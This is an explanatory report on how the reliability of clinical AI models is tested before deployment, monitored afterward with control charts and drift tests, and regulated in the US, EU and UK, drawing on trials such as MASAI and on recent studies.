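Suppose a hospital has 99 patients with known diagnoses. For each patient, it calculates a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, and it uses the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a misfit score no higher than the cutoff. If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis.

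Conformal prediction works even with a poor model, but the lists get longer, and a list of nine diseases can include the right one without helping the doctor. The 90% is also an average over patients. The lists could include the right disease in 95% of common cases but only 45% of the rarest tenth. The average therefore doesn't establish how reliable a list is for one patient, though conformal prediction does give the doctor an indication of when the model is unsure. Marconi and Cabitza found that only 0.3% of machine learning articles in leading medical informatics journals mentioned quantifying or managing uncertainty.

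Selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is low, can also come with a guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that at most 10% of the answers the model gives are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 29 correct answers in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 correct answers in a row are enough to certify the model.

A model that makes some mistakes needs more test cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many give it an 80% chance of passing. A model with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases. If the hospital wants a separate certificate for each of 50 patient groups, it needs 450 cases per group, because testing more groups creates more chances to certify a bad one by luck. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit of 10%, it needs 13,407 cases per group.

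A stricter accuracy target also means the model answers fewer cases. On a public set of skin lesion images, a model with 86% accuracy could answer every case when 80% of its answers had to be right, but only about half when the target was 90%.

Both conformal lists and certificates assume that new patients come from the same population as the labeled ones. Priye and colleagues tested what happens to certificates when this is false, using chatbot requests instead of clinical data. When they raised the share of requests the software wasn't built to handle to 30%, 75.3% of its answers were right, below the target of 90%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests.

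Next, the researchers turned some of the software's confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the requests. Reweighting the old data could not help, because the requests looked the same as before. When this affected 5% of such answers, collecting new labels brought the share of right answers back to 91.3%, but the software answered only 52% of requests. At 10%, the software could not be certified. The numbers would be different in medicine, but a hospital would face the same limits. It can reweight its old data if a disease becomes more common, but it has to collect new diagnoses if the definition of the disease changes.

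### Stress tests

A stress test doesn't need new patients, so a developer can run it long before a model reaches a hospital. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, altered the times of blood tests to see whether their kidney models relied on the timing. Another method is to compare only patients who are alike in some respect that the model shouldn't depend on.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of this kind on a neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC was 0.78 on held-out patients. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. The model had apparently learned more about which patients get urgent X-rays on which machines than about fractures, and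 the held-out test had not revealed this. The matching may exaggerate the problem, since doctors order urgent X-rays when they already suspect a fracture, and patients who all look like fracture cases are harder to tell apart.

Developers can also check a model on altered images. To test MOVAL, Li and colleagues altered brain scans in 83 ways, including changes to geometry and appearance and added noise. A developer could use the same altered scans to see whether a model still finds the lesions.

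A model that passes a stress test may still fail on a real scanner that changes images in some other way. Stress tests also depend on somebody thinking of the right change, and a software update like the one that roughly tripled Mia's recall rate is easy to overlook.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live records, stores the outputs where clinicians can't see them, and later compares them with what happened to the patients. Because nobody acts on the outputs, the model can't change the outcomes used to judge it. Youssef and colleagues suggest running a silent trial after a first test on past records. A hospital without suitable records can start with the silent trial, as researchers did with a model that predicted when COVID-19 patients would get worse. Silent trials have exposed problems described earlier, such as the incomplete live data in Michigan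 and the thresholds of Google's mammography system at 12 UK sites.

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond, and sometimes it can't measure the model's accuracy properly either. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that predicts delirium, a sudden state of confusion, partly from clinicians' notes. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed the model, and a second hospital in the same health system then ran it live without retraining, with the output visible to staff. At the second hospital, the AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital, and about three out of four alerts were false.

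After the second hospital introduced the model, the average monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. Part of the increase may have had other causes, since the study compared different patients before and after the change. But delirium is recorded only if somebody notices it. In a silent trial, many of those extra cases would probably have gone unnoticed, and the model's correct alerts about them would have counted as false alarms.

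### A randomized trial in Sweden

Randomized trials include the effect of how clinicians respond to the AI, and the Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier gave good results. Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists and followed the women for two years. They mainly measured the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings, including those the screening missed. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in that rate.

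| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. This overstates the result, because the interval includes an 18% increase.

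The higher sensitivity with AI also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some might have grown until they were found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Following the women through further screening rounds should show how many cancers belong to each group.

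The trial shows that a mammography system can keep working when it moves from its developer's data into routine care. According to ecancer, the developer had trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which may have helped. But the trial covered four sites in one country, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the software worked equally well across those groups.

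The MASAI trial's results don't transfer to other products, as Mia's recall rate in Scotland shows. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) that the trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara Detection. A later version is also a different model, so the hospital should compare the two on the same mammograms before switching.

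How well the results apply to other countries depends largely on how those countries organize screening. In the trial, the software decided whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. Two readers are standard in Europe, so a European service with the same software version and machines could expect similar results if a silent run shows a normal recall rate. In the United States, as the cardiologist Eric Topol points out, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, so the 44% reduction in reading workload may not apply. An American trial would have to compare one radiologist using the software with one working alone.

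## How predictability is monitored after deployment

A test before deployment shows how a model performs at one point in time, so a hospital has to keep checking it once clinicians start using it. The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but diagnoses can take months or years to confirm. Hospitals can also monitor the model's inputs and outputs and patients' outcomes.

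| What the hospital monitors | Example | Delay | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness of scans, share of missing blood tests | Days to months | A new scanner, a broken data feed, a different mix of patients | A new definition of the disease |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged | Days to months | Input changes that alter the model's answers | Errors that leave the number of alerts the same |
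| Measured performance | Sensitivity, calibration | Months to years | A loss of accuracy from any cause | Failures in groups too small to measure |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, late diagnoses | Months to years | Alerts that clinicians ignore or trust too much | Whether the model caused the change |

In the Scottish mammography study, a software update roughly tripled the share of women Mia would have recalled. A clinic that counted recalls would have noticed the change quickly, without knowing who had cancer. But a clinic needs new diagnoses to find errors caused by a change in how the disease is defined.

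Patient outcomes matter most, but they can change for many reasons unrelated to the model. A trial would show what effect to expect, but few models have had one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025 and found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three.

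A model can also fail because scans never reach it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after development. In one, Cook and colleagues tracked how often staff used the software and how often the system failed to route images to it.

### Control charts

A control chart follows one number over time:

1. Choose the number, such as the average risk score of each day's patients.
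2. Record it while the model is working well, and calculate its mean and standard deviation.
3. Set limits three standard deviations above and below the mean.
4. Investigate whenever a day's value falls outside the limits.

If the daily values follow a bell curve, they will cross the limits about once in 370 days even when the model hasn't changed, which gives the hospital roughly one false alarm a year. The chart detects big jumps at once but is slow to detect small ones. Suppose the daily values normally average 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average then rises to 11. The upper limit of 13 is two standard deviations above the new average, so the chance of crossing it is 2.3% a day, and the alarm takes about 44 days on average.

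A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. If *x* is today's value and *m* is the usual mean, the running total is

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − *m* − *k*)

The hospital investigates when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up in *S*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the rise from 10 to 11 adds an average of 0.5 a day to *S*, so *S* reaches the limit after about ten days. A second chart of the same kind detects falls.

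*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies both charts to medical images. It uses them to detect a rise in CT slices taken in an unexpected plane, and to detect images other than chest X-rays in a set that should contain only chest X-rays. It also uses a CUSUM chart to detect a growing share of children's X-rays.

### Two-sample tests

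A control chart follows a single number, but a scan contains many thousands. A two-sample test compares whole sets of images instead. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used a version that works like this:

1. Take 200 images from a reference period and 200 recent ones.
2. Convert each image to a list of numbers with a neural network.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are.
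4. Mix the 400 images, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles, *b*, that gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + *b*)/1,000, and a value below 0.05 sets off the alarm.

A common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

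MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10. If 9 of the 999 shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.01. This means the images have very probably changed, but the p-value doesn't measure whether the model still reads them correctly. Even when nothing changes, the test raises an alarm 5% of the time, or two to three times a year if the hospital runs it weekly.

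### How long it takes to confirm a drop in performance

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, a hospital needs patients with confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of sick patients it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

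where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to see about 3,450 patients to collect 69 cases. At 500 patients a month, that takes seven months. By then the model will have missed about 14 of the 69 instead of 7. A fall from 90% to 85% would need 253 cases, which would take more than two years.

This assumes that every diagnosis is known immediately. In breast screening, a missed cancer may be discovered only when the woman finds a lump, so researchers often follow women for two years before they calculate sensitivity. Adding that wait to the seven months gives more than two and a half years.

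A hospital that measures a model's sensitivity too early can overestimate it, because the cases the model missed are usually diagnosed last. Say sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so the model flags 80 of 100 sick patients. Doctors confirm those 80 within days, but diagnose only 10 of the other 20 in the first six months. At that point sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the fall is almost invisible.

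Treatment can cause the opposite error, because cases of sepsis that an alarm helps prevent are never recorded. El Arab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which this feedback made successful models seem to get worse.

### Input monitoring on real chest X-rays

Input monitoring needs no diagnoses, so it could warn a hospital much sooner, provided that changes in the inputs accompany changes in performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 in an Ontario hospital system. Their model was built to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. At successive points in the data, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods, and lengthened the periods when there were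 too few images.

The drift test detected the change when COVID-19 arrived and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. The model's average AUC hardly moved, so a hospital that took the alarm as a sign of worse performance would have been wrong, at least by that measure.

But the average may have hidden some harm. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site. Overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too.

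Small changes were hard to detect. The researchers assembled sets of images in which they replaced some of the usual patients with men. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected the change only when they had replaced 40% of the patients. With 500 images, it never detected the change. A clinic that takes 500 X-rays a month would need eight months to collect 4,000, which is longer than the seven months it needs to confirm a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

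The test was also less sensitive to changes in the number of older patients. Replacing 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. If the same is true elsewhere, a hospital could miss changes that affect its older patients.

Results from other real data are similarly mixed. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) followed chest X-rays for 18 months around the start of the pandemic. From May 2020 the model got better at detecting lung opacity, even though the data had changed significantly. Its performance on collapsed lungs fluctuated widely, but it had also done so before the pandemic, so drift may not have been the cause. In the pathology study described earlier, Guan and Zhou found a large shift at both outside hospitals but a loss of accuracy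 at only one.

An earlier study, *CheXstray* (Soin, 2022), had more encouraging results. It combined several signals from chest X-ray data into one drift score, which agreed with the model's measured performance. But the drift was simulated. The researchers chose what changed, so the agreement doesn't show that a natural change would affect the score and the model's performance together.

Kore and colleagues still recommend input monitoring, mainly as a signal to check performance again. They point out that it can also expose a mistake in how a hospital measures performance. For example, a model might be wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. Each month, staff check its answers for 90 men and 10 women to match the hospital's mix of patients, and they find an error rate of about 9%. If nine in ten patients are later women, the true error rate will be about 19%, but staff who keep checking 90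 men and 10 women will still find about 9%.

### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Badea and colleagues wanted to know whether an alarm responds to harm or just to change. They used two public chest X-ray models that convert each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, *h*. The last step of each model multiplies the list by fixed weights *W* and adds constants *b*:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

The list *z* contains the model's 18 outputs, which in these models depend on only 11 independent combinations of the 1,024 numbers in *h*. That leaves 1,013 independent directions in which *h* can move without affecting any output. The researchers moved *h* in such a direction, by different amounts, in six trials. A two-sample test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in every trial, while a test on the outputs raised none. The alarms correctly detected the change in *h*, but the model's answers were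 exactly as good as before.

They then altered real X-rays in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or rotation. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%.

Monitoring internal numbers can also miss harm. In a follow-up with two newer networks, the researchers deliberately raised the outputs by a fixed amount. The larger increases made the predictions worse and triggered the output test every time, but the test on the internal numbers gave no alarm.

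The best warning sign depended on the kind of harm. The average change in predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. Its estimates were off by about 0.007, compared with 0.015 for assuming that each alteration did the average amount of harm. But for loss of AUC, it did 63% worse than that assumption, and one of the measures based on internal numbers did best.

A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure it is worried about before choosing what to monitor. These results are weak evidence for choosing any particular signal, because the changes were artificial and the two original models were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71.

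Amoukou and colleagues developed another new approach, which trains a second model to predict the first model's error on each image and then tracks the share of images with a high predicted error. Badea and colleagues tried a simple version, but their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors. It therefore had little chance of working well, and they don't consider the result a fair test of the method.

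Guan and Zhou propose monitoring the model's confidence, which closely tracked its accuracy in their data. This would not help when a model is confidently wrong, like the pathology model that classified a malignant patch as normal tissue because of the hospital the patch came from.

### Separating new patients from broken data

Some alarms are caused by faults in the data rather than changes in the patients. For example, a model might flag everyone with high blood lactate and normally catch 90% of sepsis cases. One month, only half as many patients as usual have a high value. The lactate values look much the same whether fewer sick people came to the hospital or a faulty connection to the laboratory replaced half of the results with a normal value. However, the model still catches 90% of cases in the first situation and only 45% in the second.

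Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to tell these cases apart and estimate the damage before new labels arrive. It needs older data with known outcomes, and records of how the software produced each input:

1. Use the software's records to find out what has changed in the data pipeline. They might show that a link between two databases failed for 30% of patients, or that some values are a week out of date.
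2. Reproduce each fault in the older data. If age is now missing for 60% of patients, delete it for 60% of the older patients and fill the gap in the same way as the live system does.
3. Give more weight to older patients who resemble the new ones, judging only by inputs that the faults didn't affect.
4. Run the model on the altered, reweighted data and compare its answers with the known outcomes. The result is an estimate of its current performance.
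5. Undo one fault, leave the others in place and run the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

Assuming the wrong cause for a change in the data can make a performance estimate less accurate than assuming that nothing has changed. In one experiment, a failed database link erased the recorded activity of half the customers of a music service. Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score of a model that predicted which customers would cancel. Their estimate was off by 0.16 when they reweighted the old customers as if behavior had changed, compared with 0.09 when they assumed no change.

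Combining both steps usually worked better. On twelve public datasets with added missing values, the combination estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change.

These results do not show that the method works in a hospital. The researchers simulated all the faults, and their most detailed experiments were on music subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. In most of the tests they also assumed that every fault had been found, and the estimates got worse when some had been missed. Over twelve simulated weeks at the music service, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The method cannot reproduce a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if that change leaves no trace in the data.

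The idea is still promising for hospitals, where live data can be late or incomplete, as happened with the infection model at the University of Michigan. Estimating the gain from each repair would also help staff decide what to fix first, because the size of a fault is a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In week 6 at the music service, a link to customer profiles failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little.

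### What to do after an alarm

Staff should first look for a broken data feed, because repairing one can restore performance without changing the model. If they find no fault, they can confirm diagnoses for a small sample of recent patients to see whether the model has really become less accurate. If it has, they have four main options.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients well, but its risks or alert rate are off | The next change in equipment can undo the correction |
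| Retrain | The links between inputs and outcome have changed | The new model makes different mistakes |
| Restrict | The failure affects one scanner, ward or group of patients | The same problem may exist elsewhere unnoticed |
| Switch off | Errors are serious and nobody knows the cause | Clinicians who relied on the alerts may miss cases |

Recalibration is the easier of the two updates to plan for, because its effects are easier to foresee. If it raises or lowers all predicted risks together, it leaves the order of patients unchanged, so staff can calculate beforehand which patients will cross the treatment threshold.

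Retraining is less predictable, even when it improves average accuracy. Say the old model was wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients and the new one is wrong for 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, 72 of those 80 will be patients the old model got right. Real models share some mistakes, so the number would usually be lower. But the kidney models described earlier, which differed only in their random seed, often disagreed about which alerts to withdraw. Doctors who have learned where the old model tends to fail would have to learn this again for the new one. The hospital can reduce surprises by running the new model alongside the old one, without showing doctors its results, and reviewing the patients whose result changes.

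Frequent updates also make it harder to measure performance. Of the clinic's 500 patients a month, ten have the disease. If the clinic retrains the model every three months, it collects about 30 cases for each version, less than half of the 69 it needs to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity. It can pool cases from several versions, but this measures their average performance rather than that of the version in use.

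Sometimes it is best to leave a deployed model unchanged. El Arab and colleagues report that Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model in real time and found that its performance stayed stable even though its clinical setting was changing. In the study by Kim and colleagues, monitoring that accounted for the model's own effect on outcomes could prevent harmful retraining.

Such decisions are easier if the hospital has agreed beforehand on what would make it stop using the model. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* assessed two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service against a checklist of what should be ready at launch. Plans for monitoring and stopping were less complete than those for procurement and data protection. The assessment was small and retrospective, and the researchers did not formally check whether different raters would agree.

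### How many hospitals monitor their models

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals that used machine learning reported monitoring their models after deployment, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

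These figures probably give too favorable a picture. In the type of survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals themselves report what proportion of their predictive AI they have evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after launch. A hospital that looked at one chart a year could give the same answer as one that checks confirmed diagnoses every month. An older survey found less careful practice in radiology. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), about a quarter of hospitals used AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

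The evaluation questions also covered only predictive AI, while hospitals have been adopting language models much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Most used it to write notes from recorded visits. A drift test on X-rays or blood values would be little help in checking those notes.

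Few studies have examined how clinical AI is monitored in everyday care. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, called the evidence on specific methods sparse and heterogeneous. Two years later, El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and found only 18 studies that met their criteria, few of which monitored a model in live use. Most of the 18 came from wealthy countries, and radiology was overrepresented. Hospitals varied widely in whether they monitored at all, partly because some lacked the staff or couldn't link the necessary data.

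In a November 2026 report, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil describes a review of 12 AI deployment studies, of which "zero reported formal mechanisms for ongoing clinician oversight" after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how they chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. Some deployments may also have had oversight that the studies didn't report.

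El Arab and colleagues describe several hospitals and services where human oversight continued after the software went live, so Yesil's broader claim that it vanishes is too strong. In one of these, Thomas and colleagues had consultants review cases a second time and investigated the causes of missed diagnoses. In another, Rohren and colleagues compared the software's results with radiologists' reports and found that false alarms varied with the make of scanner. They also found a probable case of a clinician trusting the software too much, which no drift test on the images could have revealed.

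## What regulators require as evidence

Hospitals largely choose how closely to monitor a model, but a manufacturer has to meet a regulator's requirements to sell one as a medical device. The argument that good data makes clinical AI predictable has five premises: good data makes a model accurate, its behavior is fixed once it is trained, its average performance determines how far an output can be trusted for one patient, the place where it is used resembles the data, and that resemblance lasts. Each of the main rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires evidence for some of these premises and assumes others.

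| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it tests | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance | In force | Accuracy on the manufacturer's test cases | Hospitals resemble those cases and continue to |
| US change plans | In force, optional | Accuracy of each update | Versions that pass the same test behave alike |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but not yet binding on medical devices | Whether the data suit the place of use, on paper | Good data makes a model accurate |
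| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Accuracy, and resistance to errors and faults | Average performance is a good guide for each patient |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Same | Whether performance holds up in use | Average performance again, and hospitals sharing their results |
| UK staged authorization | Government has agreed to explore it | Performance at the first hospitals | Later hospitals resemble the first ones |

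None of these rules tests the premise about single patients, because a manufacturer can satisfy all of them with averages.

### The United States

Nearly all AI devices on the US market entered through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer names a similar device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question. For software that reads images, the evidence is often a test on past scans with known diagnoses.

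Comparing new devices with a predicate can let standards slip. If each device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in five steps. The FDA sets no such fixed allowance and can ask for more data, but a device that is as good as its predicate may still not be good enough for a particular hospital.

The FDA clears a particular version of a model, so variation between training runs matters little until the manufacturer wants to update it. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

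Such a plan suits recalibration well. For example, a plan for the mammography software Mia could have specified how its manufacturer should set a new threshold after an update to the X-ray machines. Retraining is harder to approve in advance because the FDA has to judge a procedure for producing models that don't exist yet, and two retrained models can pass the same test but make different mistakes.

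A bad update can also pass by luck. Suppose a plan requires an update to find at least 88% of 200 cancers. An update with a true sensitivity of 85% has about a 14% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tests four such updates a year, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is more than 40%. A plan can reduce this risk by requiring more cases or limiting the number of attempts.

The FDA has less evidence about a device once it is in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including which measures to follow, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no requirements on anyone. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, was among those that replied, according to its *AI resources* page.

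A year later, the FDA contracted ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, as ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze at least 12 months of their data and publish the results on public dashboards. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory.

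This is the first US program on the list that would directly check whether hospitals resemble the test data and continue to do so, but it won't have results for some time. At a conference in November, ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The hospitals that join will probably have better staff and data systems than most, so the dashboards may show devices performing better than they would elsewhere. Twelve months is also short. A hospital with ten cases of a disease a month would collect 120, enough to detect a ten-point fall in a model's sensitivity but less than half the number needed to detect a five-point fall.

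### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law in regulating the data themselves. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place where people will use the system. Most AI that counts as a medical device is high-risk, because an outside body has to assess it before sale.

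Besides clean records, Article 10 requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A company that used the cost of care as a measure of illness, as in the US program for patients with complex needs, would have to write that assumption down, so an assessor could object to it.

Data that meet Article 10 can still produce an inaccurate model, so Article 15 regulates performance separately. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure, which is sensible because the highest achievable accuracy varies so much between tasks. It also requires systems to withstand errors and faults, so a stress test would be natural evidence.

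For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later training data. This requirement less clearly covers a frozen model retrained once a year, even though a single retraining silenced the sepsis alarm in the earlier example.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing performance data for as long as the system is in use. This is the Act's most direct test of whether a model keeps working in new places and in later years. Much of the necessary information, such as confirmed diagnoses, belongs to hospitals, so a developer can do little if they don't share it.

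These three articles do not yet bind manufacturers whose AI is high-risk because it is a medical device. The Act, passed in 2024, set them to apply to these manufacturers from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply directly. The Commission wanted to spare manufacturers overlapping requirements, but the duties would then reach devices only through later rules under medical device law, which nobody has written yet.

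For now, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It already requires clinical evidence before sale and surveillance afterward, though it was not written with AI training data in mind.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has the most ambitious plans of the three, but most are not yet law. Under the current rules, many manufacturers classify their own software as Class I, the lowest-risk group, and only have to register it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that this leaves the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood. Software that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review may not count as a medical device. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor the devices they sell and report serious incidents.

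The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, has been looking for gaps in these rules through a program called AI Airlock. Companies and regulators work together to see how real products fare under the rules. The program began with a pilot involving MHRA partners, including Philips. The second phase selected seven products from 51 applicants and ended in March 2026.

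The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) reports that real-world performance was difficult to reproduce in controlled tests. It also reports that generative systems' behavior could shift significantly without deliberate design changes, and that users may check a device's output less carefully as they come to trust it. These findings contradict the assumptions that the setting where a device is used resembles the data and will continue to do so. However, the report covers only seven products, too few to show how common these problems are.

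The MHRA also set up a national commission, which published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's main idea to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorization only after the model had performed well there. The commission also recommended monitoring devices for as long as they are in use, giving the public searchable safety information and strengthening the MHRA's enforcement powers.

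HTN adds that the first hospitals would have to show they are ready for AI. This protects patients but makes the evidence less general, because a model that does well in hospitals chosen for their good data systems and trained staff may do worse in others. Full authorization would therefore again depend on assuming that new sites resemble the tested ones.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says that the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to devices by December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. But the government promised only to explore staged authorization.

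### How authorized devices fare

Studies of clinical evidence reach different totals depending on what they count. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorized and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Another 144 had been tested only on past data, and 148 had been tested prospectively, on patients enrolled after the test began.

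A later study, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026), used a stricter standard and could link only 34 of 1,357 authorized devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because a manufacturer can run a small prospective test without registering it as a trial. Manufacturers' applications may also contain unpublished evidence, but hospitals can't read it when judging whether a device suits their patients.

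Recalls show some of what goes wrong after authorization. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were concentrated among devices with little or no clinical evaluation.

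This is some evidence that better testing before sale would prevent failures, but it doesn't establish cause, since devices with and without clinical tests also differ in other ways. Early recalls may also look more typical than they are, because many of the 950 devices were recent and had little time to be recalled late. For the same reason, manufacturers will probably end up recalling more than 6.3% of them.

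A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault. If a model's sensitivity falls, each extra missed cancer looks like an ordinary miss, so a doctor who sees one has no reason to report a defect. An incident database would therefore be better at catching crashes than a loss of accuracy. Nor can it be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't record how many patients the software assessed without incident.

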